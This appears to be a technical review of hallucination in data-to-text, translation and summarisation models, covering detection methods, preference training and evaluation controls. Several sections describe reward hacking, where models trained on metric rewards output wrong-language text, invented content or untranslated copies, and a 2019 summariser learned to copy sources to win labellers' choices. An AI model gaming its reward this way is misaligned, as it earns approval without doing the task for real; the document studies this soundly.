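Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, kept WikiBio's texts as they were and gave the model a label showing how much unsupported content each one contained. The first step is to estimate that amount for every training pair. Filippova tried two ways of doing so. The simpler one counts words. With W_x for the set of words in the table x and W_y for the set of words in the text y:

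hal(x, y) = 1 − |W_y ∩ W_x| / |W_y|

Without its dates, the sentence about Dahlquist has ten different words: Michael, Dahlquist, was, a, drummer, in, the, Seattle, band, Silkworm. Four of them are in the fact box, so the score is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Like other measures of word overlap, the method penalises paraphrase, and it also counts correct inferences as unsupported.

The second way compares two models with the same architecture. One is trained to predict the texts without the tables, and the other with them. Both then process a human-written text word by word. A word counts as unsupported if the model with the table predicts a different word and gives the actual word a lower probability than the model without the table does. The score is the number of unsupported words divided by the length of the text.

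In Filippova's example, a table lists a person's profession as writer but gives no nationality, and the text reads "is a french writer". After "a", the model with the table gives "writer" a high probability, while the model without it spreads its probability over many words, including a little on "french". The model without the table therefore gives "french" a higher probability than the other model does, so the word counts as unsupported. This method tolerates inference more than word counting does. For example, one text describes Ozren Nedoklan as a Yugoslav footballer and manager, though his table has no field for occupation. Word counting gives the text a high hallucination score, but comparing the two models gives it a score of zero, because the names of his clubs and his years as a manager make the description predictable.

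The next step is to divide the training pairs into five equal groups by score and put a label at the start of each input, from hal_0 for the lowest scores to hal_4 for the highest. The model then trains as usual on all the pairs and learns what kind of text goes with each label. When the model describes a new table, the user sets the label to hal_0.

Filippova had people rate descriptions of 200 tables, with three ratings for each. Coverage is the average number of table cells whose content appears in the description.

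| Model | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Label from word counting | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Label from two models | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The label from word counting gave the largest gain in faithful descriptions but slightly reduced coverage, while the label from two models did not reduce it. Raters often used "mostly faithful" for likely inferences, such as calling someone born in Paris French, so much of the difference between the two labels may depend on how one treats such inferences. BLEU fell from 41.0 to about 36 with either label, as the overlap score did for the better-supported XSum summaries.

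Training only on the cleanest fifth of the data, as measured by word counting, worked less well. BLEU dropped to 31.9, and the model included less of the information in the tables. Models evidently still learn useful things about writing biographies from the noisier texts.

The label is an early control over unsupported content that needs no reward, and the user can change it for each input without retraining. At hal_0 the model imitates the cleanest fifth of the human-written texts, so training gives it no reason to become more literal than they are, whereas a reward for faithfulness can push it further. The label can also favour short texts. Filippova suspected that word counting might give hal_0 to the shortest fifth of the data, and the descriptions produced with that label averaged 17.8 word pieces, against 18.7 with the two-model label.

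Later researchers used the label as a baseline on XSum. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) applied the control to individual words instead of whole texts.

### Do larger models make fewer errors?

Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, fine-tuned 19 models from the Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families on five datasets. The largest had 13 billion parameters. Four automatic metrics scored the outputs for consistency with the data, and inconsistency was 1 minus the score. Despite the title, inconsistency generally fell as models grew. The proposed curve is

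inconsistency = C × exp(−kx) + D

where x is the model's size in billions of parameters and D is the level at which errors settle. In the better fits, k lay between 0.6 and 1.8. At k = 1, a model with 3 billion parameters has already shed 95 percent of the inconsistency that size can remove. Mahapatra and colleagues accordingly put the levelling-off at about 3 to 4 billion parameters.

The general decline is believable, but the exponential curve is not well established. Each fit estimates three numbers from five to eight models, and at most two of those models have more than 4 billion parameters, the range where the curve is supposed to be flat. The BLOOM fits often failed the study's own test of fit. For OPT on one dataset, the curve's error on held-out models ran into the thousands, even though the quantity being predicted cannot exceed 1. No people rated the outputs. The decline also depended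 on how the models generated text. When they favoured the most probable words instead of sampling, inconsistency increased with size on two of the datasets, which cover restaurants and video games.

Training can matter as much as size. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) cite an earlier finding in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* that 76 to 86 percent of texts by open 7-billion-parameter models contained at least one error. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on descriptions written by a much larger model. The smaller model made fewer errors than others of its size, and on two of five kinds of data it also beat a much larger fine-tuned model. A separate check of coverage indicated that it had not done this by leaving out information.

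*LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) describes language models that write a rule-based program to turn the data into text, so no language model generates the text itself. Six experts checked descriptions of 100 records for unsupported facts and found them in 40 percent of the outputs from fine-tuned BART, 5 percent of those from Llama 3.3 and none of those from the program. The program left out information as often as Llama did, in 6 percent of cases.

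### Checking statements by running code

Language models are imperfect judges of table descriptions. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, asked several models to mark errors in such texts and found only moderate agreement with human annotators. Code can check sums and comparisons more directly by computing the answer, so it can accept the 165 mm of rain and reject 175 mm.

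Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, tested this on 100 artificial tables of 15 rows each. Four models wrote 20 statements per table using words such as "all", "some" and "most". In "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired", let R be the set of people over 70 and S the set of people who are self-employed or retired. The statement is true when

|R ∩ S| > ½ |R|

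Each model then received its own statements and the column names, but not the values, and wrote a Python function to test each statement. Running the functions on the table gave the verdicts. "Grounded" statements refer only to things in the table.

| Model | Grounded | True according to the code | True according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 48.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 71.3% | 75.3% |
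| GPT-OSS 20B | 96.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.5% | 93.8% | 96.5% |

The models added almost nothing from outside the tables, but the smallest model got about half of its inferences wrong. Within each family the larger model did better, yet GPT-OSS 20B beat a Llama model more than three times its size. The two families differ both in training and in whether they reason before answering, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

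People judged the statements for 30 tables per model and agreed with the code 91.2 percent of the time. Agreement was 97.5 percent for GPT-OSS 120B but only 79.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, whose code was also the least reliable. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the code rejected a statement that people considered true. Some functions treated "most" as "all", and others required both halves of an "or" statement to be true. Some tables also dropped out because a model failed to produce statements or working code, leaving 78 to 95 tables per model.

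A reward based on such a check would not favour copied wording, because the code tests whether a statement is true, not how closely it resembles the table. But a model could still get the full reward with weak statements like "Some patients are over 40". Eida and colleagues measured how many rows and columns the statements drew on, and all four models covered most of both. A model could also score well on that measure by making one weak but true statement about every column.

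## Translation: rare detached outputs and preference training

A translation that turns "Tuesday" into "Thursday" contradicts its source, so by the broad definition it contains a hallucination. Translation researchers usually call this a mistranslation and keep "hallucination" for output that is completely detached from the source sentence or stuck repeating itself. Such output is rare in widely used languages. One recent model produced it in 0.01 to 0.46 percent of translations, depending on the target language. But people who need a translation usually cannot read the source, so they have no warning when a fluent sentence is about the wrong thing.

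### Detached and repetitive output

Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, divide hallucinations into three types, with examples from a German–English model:

| Type | What the source means | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | Go up to your room, open the windows and marvel at the view | "The staff were very friendly and helpful." |
| Strongly detached | In Stockholm above all, bus and underground tickets cost too much | "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." |
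| Oscillatory | When the rules make a compromise impossible, one speaks of aporia | "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." |

In this scheme, a dropped clause or a wrong name does not count as a hallucination, because the model was still translating the source sentence.

The definition of hallucination in translation has changed over the years. The first study of the problem, *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* by Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), is usually cited under the name of a co-author, Katherine Lee. It also counted very short outputs and untranslated copies of the source as hallucinations. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) excluded both in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) includes untranslated text again, on the grounds that any failure to follow the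 instruction to translate is a failure of faithfulness.

### What triggers them

Agarwal and colleagues showed that hallucinations are easy to find. They translated sentences, changed each one slightly, for instance by adding a stray word, and translated it again. Sometimes the second translation was unrelated to the first.

Raunak and colleagues investigated which sentences are vulnerable to this. They trained ten models on random subsets of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs, and measured how much better the models translated a sentence when its pair was in their training data. A large difference suggests that a model has memorised the pair. They then put each of 30 common words in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others. The added words caused hallucinations when the models translated 51 of the memorised sentences and 1 of the others.

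Mismatched training pairs can also trigger hallucinations, and the kind of mismatch affects the kind of hallucination. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 bad pairs to the training data, about 12 percent of the total. In one version, they paired each of 21 German sentences with 1,000 unrelated English ones, and the model's translations of 16 of those 21 sentences became repetitive. In another, they paired each of 21 English sentences with 1,000 unrelated German ones. For 8 of 21 German sentences it had not seen, the model then produced an English sentence copied from its training data. The score on an ordinary test set hardly changed in either case, so the average alone would not have revealed the problem.

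Guerreiro and colleagues looked for hallucinations in ordinary use, without provoking them as those experiments did. From about 1.3 million translations they picked 3,415, most of them because a detection method had flagged them, and professional translators identified 294 hallucinations. The researchers then took 200 suspicious translations, generated ten alternatives for each and kept the one with the highest automatic quality score. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 percent, and the hallucination rate fell to a third of its earlier level. They conclude that most hallucinations arise by chance during generation, since the same model can usually produce a good translation too. Fully detached output was the hardest to repair.

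Hallucinations can be common in translations of languages with little training data. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested language models on Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, and found hallucinations throughout. In many cases, every translation in a set of medical conversations was unrelated to its source.

### Training a model on its own failures

If a model can usually produce a good translation as well as a bad one, a developer can use the good one to train the model not to produce the bad one. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) did this in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* with ALMA-7B-R, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2 and tuned for translation. They had it translate between 2 and 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages.

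To find the hallucinations, they used BLASER 2.0-QE, a model that rates how close two sentences in different languages are in meaning, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). For a source x and a translation y, the hallucination score is

HS(x, y) = 1 − BLASER(x, y)/5

A translation counts as a hallucination when HS is at least 0.5, which means a BLASER rating of 2.5 or lower. Native speakers read the flagged Chinese and German translations in a development set and found severe errors in 97 percent of the Chinese ones and 87 percent of the German ones. The threshold therefore gives few false alarms, at least in these two languages. The check could not measure how many hallucinations score below 0.5.

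To correct each flagged translation, Tang and colleagues next drew 40 new translations from ALMA-7B-R, excluding any next word with a probability below 2 percent. They ranked the results with LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from many languages as points in one space, and kept the translation closest to the source. This re-ranking, a form of best-of-n sampling, brought the hallucination score below 0.5 for 99.6 percent of flagged sentences in the development set. Translating the sentence with a different model worked for 96.5 percent.

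The final step trains the model on these pairs. Let y⁺ be the corrected translation, y⁻ the hallucinated one, p the model's probability and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In its basic form, the loss that training minimises is

loss = −log σ( β × log( p(y⁺|x) / p(y⁻|x) ) ) − log p(y⁺|x)

The first term shrinks as the corrected translation becomes more probable relative to the hallucination, and the second as its own probability rises. Tang and colleagues also give more weight to pairs whose hallucination scores differ more. The loss uses no reference model or KL penalty, and β, which they set to 0.1, only scales the comparison between the two translations.

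The second term keeps the model writing sensible translations. The first depends only on a ratio, so training can reduce it by making both translations less likely, as long as the hallucination's probability falls more. If p(y⁺) falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹² and p(y⁻) from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶, the ratio improves ten-thousandfold, and the lost probability goes to other texts that nobody has checked. Something like this may explain the results Tang and colleagues got when they trained with the first term alone. Hallucinations in Czech fell from 202 to 10, but in Russian they rose from 186 to 83,836, or about 18 percent of all translations. With the second term alone, which trains the model to imitate the corrected translations, the average rate fell only from 0.127 to 0.078 percent.

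With both terms, and with ALMA's original preference data mixed in, hallucinations nearly disappeared from a test set of about 473,000 sentences:

| From English into | Hallucinations before | Rate before | Hallucinations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Czech | 179 | 0.04% | 4 |
| Russian | 196 | 0.04% | 0 |
| Icelandic | 388 | 0.08% | 35 |
| Chinese | 2,192 | 0.46% | 80 |

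The average hallucination rate fell by 96 percent, to 0.005 percent. Including the original preference data helped preserve general translation quality, which Tang and colleagues measured with COMET, a family of models trained to predict human ratings of translations. Training only on the hallucination pairs lowered the average COMET score from 81.8 to 80.8, while mixing in the original data kept it at 81.6.

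The training also reduced hallucination in languages it had not covered. The average rate across Spanish, French and Italian fell by 89 percent, from 0.273 to 0.030 percent, with almost no change in overall quality. French had the smallest reduction and lost 0.7 COMET points.

### Training and scoring with the same detector

The study used BLASER to select the hallucinations for training, to approve the corrections and to measure the result. The model could therefore learn to avoid the hallucinations that BLASER detects but still produce those it misses, in which case the 96 percent figure would overstate the gain.

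The results at other thresholds are consistent with some inflation. When Tang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.45, the reduction was 87 percent, and at 0.4 it was 75 percent. Most of the remaining hallucinations also scored just above 0.5. But this evidence is ambiguous, because a lower threshold also counts milder errors that the training did not target.

Tang and colleagues ran one check with a different detector, which counts repeated phrases. It flags a translation if its most frequent four-word sequence appears at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source. By this measure, the rate fell from 0.81 to 0.06 percent, a reduction of 92 percent. This detector is independent of BLASER, so the improvement in repetitive output is real. Repetition made up 58 to 86 percent of the original hallucinations, depending on the language.

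The counter cannot detect a fluent translation that is unrelated to its source, such as a sentence about a hotel when the source was about bus tickets. The native speakers judged only translations made before the training, so BLASER provides the only evidence that the training reduced detached output. The counter also flagged over six times as many of the original translations as BLASER did. Either BLASER misses a good deal of repetition or the counter flags harmless cases, so the true hallucination rate is less certain than figures like 0.127 percent suggest.

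Errors too mild for the 0.5 threshold are far more common. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *M2PO*, found that two widely used quality metrics often gave misleadingly high scores to translations that were fluent and mostly right but added or omitted something. Preference training on one of these metrics left such partial errors in 6.1 percent of translations, about the same as training the model only to imitate good examples. Wang and colleagues then had a language model grade how fully each translation matched its source, and multiplied the metric's score by a factor between 0.1 and 1 according to the grade. Partial errors fell to 3.0 percent.

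That measurement came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not used in the training. It estimates how much of the source's meaning survives in the translation, so it is better at catching omissions than additions. Human experts checked for both in a blind evaluation of 450 translations, and judged 73 percent of the original model's translations fully faithful, compared with 89 percent of the trained model's.

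### A translation metric as the reward

Tang and colleagues used their detector to build a fixed set of pairs and trained on it once. A developer can instead score the model's new translations at every training step, but then any weakness in the metric can harm the model repeatedly.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, tried this with quality estimation, which scores a translation against the source rather than against a human translation. In each round, the model wrote eight translations of each sentence, then trained on the one that scored highest. The method does not keep the model close to its reference model, so the model can drift further with each round.

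In three of four settings, the reward rose while translation quality fell, as measured by BLEURT, a metric that compares the output with a human translation. He and colleagues traced the fall to mistakes that the reward model preferred to correct translations. In one example, the source is a heading about how to drink Red Label whisky:

| Output for a Chinese source | Reward |
|---|---|
| A correct English translation | 2.84 |
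| A German translation, though the task was English | 4.58 |
| The English translation plus five invented tips on drinking responsibly | 5.60 |

Outputs of the wrong length or in the wrong language were rare early in training and surged later. Once a few of them had scored well enough on the metric to be selected, the model trained on them and produced more. He and colleagues count repetition among the length errors and untranslated copying among the language errors.

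The worst case was NLLB, a translation model covering 200 languages, when trained on language pairs with less data, such as Ukrainian and Czech. Its BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4 during training, while its COMET score rose by 2.4 points even though many outputs were in the wrong language. COMET failed as a check because it is closely related to the reward model and misses similar errors. BLASER might have failed in the same way in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

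He and colleagues then excluded every translation that was in the wrong language or whose length was out of proportion to the source. In the same setting, BLEURT rose to 65.9 instead of falling. Professional translators rated English-to-Chinese translations by another model trained this way as good as or better than the originals in 92.5 percent of cases, and Chinese-to-English translations in 87.3 percent. He and colleagues say that hallucinations remain a problem, since an invented sentence of normal length in the right language passes both tests.

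Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran into that problem in *RIVAL*, which deals with English subtitles for Chinese videos. They trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve, and the reward model chose correctly 99.5 percent of the time. But when they trained Qwen on this reward, its translations began to include content that was not in the source. The reward kept rising and the length of the translations looked normal. As judged by GPT-4o, Qwen's translations first approached GPT-4o's in quality and then fell behind again.

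The 99.5 percent figure was misleading because it described translations from Qwen before training. Training changed how Qwen wrote and introduced kinds of error that the reward model had not been trained on. The training included a KL penalty, but it evidently did not keep Qwen close enough to its starting point for the reward model to stay reliable.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues retrained the reward model on Qwen's latest translations and then resumed training Qwen. After one such update, GPT-4o gave Qwen's subtitle translations an average rating of 3.68 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.46 for a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations. After the next update, the rating fell to 3.53, while a COMET metric rose slightly. For other translation data, Li and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict word overlap with a good translation, and the scores improved from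 round to round. The subtitle ratings warrant some caution because GPT-4o was judging how well other models matched a standard it had set.

Metric rewards can also work. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained two sizes of NLLB on the average of LaBSE similarity and a COMET quality estimate, with a KL penalty. Character overlap with human translations, which was not part of the reward, rose for all 13 target languages. They suspect reward hacking only for Yoruba in the larger model, where overlap rose by just 0.12 points and a separate COMET metric fell. The worst result in He and colleagues' study also came from NLLB, so the choice of model alone does not explain the difference. The combined reward, the penalty and the shorter training could each have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say which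 did.

### Untranslated copies

A summary that copies sentences from its source may be clumsy, but readers can still understand it and it is nearly always faithful. An untranslated copy of the source is just as faithful, but it is useless to anyone who needs a translation. A reward that measures only agreement in meaning does not penalize it, because the copy adds and omits nothing. Names, brands and some technical terms are small exceptions, since they should often stay untranslated.

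Translation models copied their source text long before anyone trained them on quality metrics, because some of the "translations" in web-scraped training data are copies of the source. Beam search, the usual way of generating a translation, made the problem worse. It keeps several partial translations at each step and looks for a complete one with the highest total probability. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) explains that this favours copies because, although a model is unlikely to begin one, each further copied word is easy to predict once it has.

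Suppose the model has a 1 percent chance of starting to copy and is then almost certain to continue, so the whole copy has a probability of about 1 percent. A good 20-word translation in which each word has a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 percent, because the rest is spread over many other wordings. The copy is the most probable single output, so a more thorough search is more likely to find it, even though random sampling would rarely produce it. In *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019), exact copies rose from 0.4 percent of outputs when the search kept 4 candidates to 3.8 percent when it kept 100.

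The amount of copying in the training data also affects how often a model copies its source. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) added 10 percent of untranslated sentences to a training set, and 57 percent of the outputs then resembled the source more than the correct translation. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used a similar share of copies and found them in about half of the outputs from beam search. The figure fell below 10 percent with a method that draws many translations and keeps the one most similar to the rest, because a rare copy has little in common with the other candidates.

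Reward training can bring copying back even when the data is clean. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mending the Holes* that models trained on quality-estimation rewards ended up repeating the source sentence in some languages, and that the metric gave those copies a perfect score. This is clearly reward hacking, since the models scored well without translating anything.

Liu and colleagues used MetricX, which runs from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. For an English sentence that the model should have translated into Chinese, an English rewording scored −3.08 and a Korean translation scored −2.36. A Chinese translation with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry about safety scored best of the three, at −2.05.

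Their solution adds two checks to the reward. A program identifies the language of the output, and the wrong language gets −25. Another program matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. With m words in the source, n in the translation and k matched pairs, the reward gains 20 × F, where

F = 2PR/(P + R), with P = k/n and R = k/m

Added words lower P and omitted words lower R. Suppose a ten-word source has a fifteen-word translation, and ten of those words match. Then P is 0.67, R is 1 and F is 0.8, so the penalty for the five extra words is 4 points. MetricX's scores for the three faulty outputs differ by much less, about one point.

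The matching program also has a weakness, because a word copied from the source matches itself very well. Liu and colleagues found that models learned to leave some words untranslated in otherwise correct sentences, and that the language check often missed these words. They added another program to remove them before scoring. Across 1,414 language directions, models translated better after training with the full reward than before.

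Even so, a reward for matching words favours literal translation. A correct English translation of a German idiom may share no individual word meanings with the original. Wang and colleagues note that training constraints based on word alignment often lower general translation quality. Over-literal translation is probably the closest a model can come to copying the source and still pass a language check.

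## OpenAI's 2019 summarisers: human feedback that taught copying

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to write summaries that people preferred. It learned to copy nearly everything from the source, and invented content almost disappeared. Later models have done much the same when an automatic checker rewarded them for summaries that the source supported, but the 2019 model's reward came from people, who might be expected to dislike so much copying.

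### The experiment

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They gave it a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail, or a Reddit post, followed by "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read"), which people often write before a summary. The model then wrote up to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words).

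Workers at the data-labelling company Scale AI read each text and four summaries of it, then picked the best summary. Their instructions described a good summary as useful, accurate on the important points and understandable on its own, and a bad one as including information that was not in the text. The instructions did not mention copying.

Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 of these choices per dataset to train a reward model, which gives each summary y of a text x a score r(x, y). It predicts that a labeller will pick summary b from the four with probability

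P(b) = exp( r(x, y_b) ) / Σ exp( r(x, y_i) ), summed over the four summaries

Training raises the reward model's scores for the summaries people picked, relative to the alternatives. The researchers then trained GPT-2 on these scores with a KL penalty, setting β to 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. Labellers kept judging GPT-2's latest summaries during this training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. This protects against the problem in Li and colleagues' subtitle experiment, where training produced errors that were absent from the reward model's training data.

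For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of GPT-2 to imitate the human-written summaries in each dataset (the supervised model). They gave a further copy the same training, followed by reward training. They also checked 30 summaries per model and dataset themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported all its statements. The copying figures come from OpenAI's post about the same work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

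| Summaries by | Copied sentences, news | Copied sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 8% | 4% | 6/30 | 6/30 |
| Reward training only | 98% | 71% | 29/30 | 26/30 |
| Supervised | 16% | 3% | 19/30 | 8/30 |
| Supervised, then reward training | 30% | 6% | 20/30 | 11/30 |
| People | 3% | 1% | not checked | not checked |

In their text, Ziegler and colleagues give the copier's accuracy as 95 percent for news and 90 percent for Reddit, though their counts come to 97 and 87 percent. Each percentage is based on 30 summaries, so the difference hardly matters. The supervised models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together.

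A modest preference for copying is enough to produce this much copying. If each sentence is treated as a separate output and every copied sentence gets the same extra reward d, the odds of copying at the optimum grow by a factor of exp(d/β). For news, the odds rose from about 0.09 to 39, a factor of about 430, so d is 0.1 × ln 430, or roughly 0.6. For Reddit, the same calculation gives about 0.12. Both figures are fairly small, because Ziegler and colleagues scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 across GPT-2's original summaries. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the true value of d was probably larger.

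Why supervised training beforehand made such a difference is less clear. On news, the supervised model copied twice as often as the original GPT-2, yet after reward training it copied less than a third as often as the model that had skipped supervised training. The supervised model's own sentences were accurate much more often than GPT-2's, so it may have had less reward to gain from copying. But on Reddit it was hardly more accurate than GPT-2, so that cannot be the whole explanation.

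The reward-trained model copied selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the source for 78 percent of news articles and 28 percent of Reddit posts. When a text opened with an uninformative preamble, such as "hello" in a Reddit post, those figures fell to 1.4 and 0.2 percent. GPT-2 already skipped preambles before any reward training, so this selectivity does not show that the reward taught the model anything beyond copying.

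### What the labellers preferred

Labellers then compared the copier with its alternatives on 1,024 texts per dataset. The table gives the percentage of texts for which at least two of three labellers chose the copier.

| Copier compared with | News | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 91 | 96 |
| Supervised model | 80 | 97 |
| Supervised model with reward training | 74 | 80 |
| Human-written summaries | 84 | 96 |
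| First three sentences of the text | 40 | 45 |

Oddly, the last two rows show that labellers overwhelmingly preferred the copier to human writers, but liked it slightly less than a rule that involves no learning and takes the first three sentences of every text.

One of two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offer is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The labellers were supposed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. GPT-2 occasionally copied sentences, these were accurate, and training reinforced the copying. This accounts well for the copying model's lead over the other models, but not for its lead over the human-written summaries, which the researchers say in their post they found accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

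The other explanation is that labellers used copying as a quick check, since finding a sentence in the source is faster than reading carefully enough to check a paraphrase. Quality control was weak because labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, and a careless worker's choices could enter the training data before anyone noticed. On Reddit posts, a researcher and a labeller picked the same summary out of four 38 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for two researchers and 25 percent for guessing. The low agreement fits the shortcut explanation, but it would also fit careful labellers with different tastes.

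### How much of this was reward hacking

Labellers repeatedly chose the copying model's summaries, so it was not getting high reward scores for summaries they disliked. Its accuracy was also real, since the instructions called for summaries without outside information and it produced them far more reliably than any other model in the experiment.

If the model was reward hacking, it exploited the labellers. Labellers who pick copied text to save time are rewarding summaries that are easy to check, and a model can earn that reward without conveying the main point. Whether this happened depends on whether the copied summaries were actually worse than the human-written ones, which seems to differ between news and Reddit.

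*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is a follow-up by many of the same researchers, who trained their labellers carefully and paid them by the hour. These labellers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, against 5.54. The three sentences were 50 percent longer, but they were still slightly ahead after an adjustment for length, at 5.68. The researchers examined 20 comparisons in which the human-written summary had lost badly. Thirteen of these summaries left out a key point, often because they were written for people who had already seen the headline, and ten added facts that were not in the article. The 2019 labellers may therefore have had good reasons to prefer summaries copied from news articles.

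The careful labellers rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts. One post asks for advice about a boyfriend who neglects his studies for a video game. Its first two sentences only greet readers and say the couple have been happily dating for a year. Used as a summary, those sentences received 7 for accuracy but 2 overall, while the human-written summary received 7 for both. In 2019, labellers had preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97 percent of Reddit posts. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the follow-up removed the shortest human-written summaries, many of which were poor. Even so, the case for reward hacking is much stronger on Reddit than on news.

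### Comparing systems that copy equally

When a new method makes summaries more faithful, the improvement may come entirely from extra copying. *FEQA* (2020) observed that factual errors become more frequent as summary sentences become more abstractive. A fair test must therefore compare the method with something that copies just as much but has no other advantage. In 2019, taking the first three sentences of the source was a rough control of this kind, and the trained model did not beat it.

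Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, built a more precise control. They sorted the training examples of Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, into four groups by how many of each headline's words occur in the article's first sentence, which is the source. They then trained a copy of BART on each group, and another on all the data as a baseline. People judged 200 headlines from each model. The four control models form a curve that gives the faithfulness to expect at each level of copy coverage:

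| Model | Copy coverage | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Control, least extractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Control, second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Control, third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Control, most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict, which often contain unsupported facts. It looks like an improvement of 3.8 points over the baseline, but it also copies more. A straight line between the two nearest control models gives an expected faithfulness at 79.6 percent coverage of

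86.7 + (89.2 − 86.7) × (79.6 − 73.6)/(86.9 − 73.6) ≈ 87.8

Loss truncation scores about 0.6 points below that, so a model that simply copied as much would have done equally well. Ladhak and colleagues call the difference from the curve effective faithfulness.

The researchers' selector takes one headline from each control model and picks the least extractive one that a support checker accepts. Its faithfulness is about 2.5 points above the 81.7 percent expected from the curve. When human judgements replaced the checker, the chosen headlines were 98 percent faithful at almost the same coverage, so the control models nearly always produced at least one faithful headline. A better checker could clearly make the selector much more faithful.

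With 200 headlines per system, differences of one or two points could easily be chance. The control may also be too demanding. A training headline that shares few words with its source is more likely to contain added facts, so training on the extractive quarters removes bad examples as well as encouraging copying. That might be why the baseline, which was trained on all the data, fell almost 4 points below the curve.

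Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, avoid this problem by keeping the model fixed and changing only how it generates text. For each copied fragment of ℓ words, they multiply the summary's probability by

2^(−ℓ²/h²)

With h = 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability, and a run of eight cuts it to a sixteenth. Lower values of h penalise copying more, and inverting the factor rewards it. People then judged 10,200 summaries. The abstractiveness score below is close to 0 for a text that copies everything and 100 for one that shares no wording with its source.

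| Setting | CNN/Daily Mail model: abstractiveness | Faithful | XSum model: abstractiveness | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rewarded, h = 2 | 9.7 | 94.8% | 74.5 | 51.7% |
| No change | 17.6 | 91.2% | 80.8 | 45.3% |
| Copying penalised, h = 4 | 43.5 | 87.0% | 84.0 | 43.7% |
| Copying penalised, h = 2 | 70.8 | 76.7% | 88.3 | 40.7% |

Both models are less faithful when they copy less, but copying explains only part of the difference between them. At an abstractiveness of 50, the trend lines show faithfulness of 84.4 percent for the CNN/Daily Mail model and 56.7 percent for the XSum model. The XSum model scored this low even though the judges saw each article with its first sentence restored. It had evidently learned to add facts as well as to rephrase.

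Dreyer and colleagues also propose a combined score that weights faithfulness twice as heavily as abstractiveness. The CNN/Daily Mail model scores 74.7 with the strongest penalty on copying, even though about 23 percent of the sentences judged were unfaithful. It scores 66.5 when copying is rewarded, with about 5 percent unfaithful. Few people who rely on summaries at work would accept that many more unfaithful sentences in return for new wording. The control curve seems the better tool, because it separates faithfulness from copying without requiring a judgment about how much faithfulness new wording is worth.

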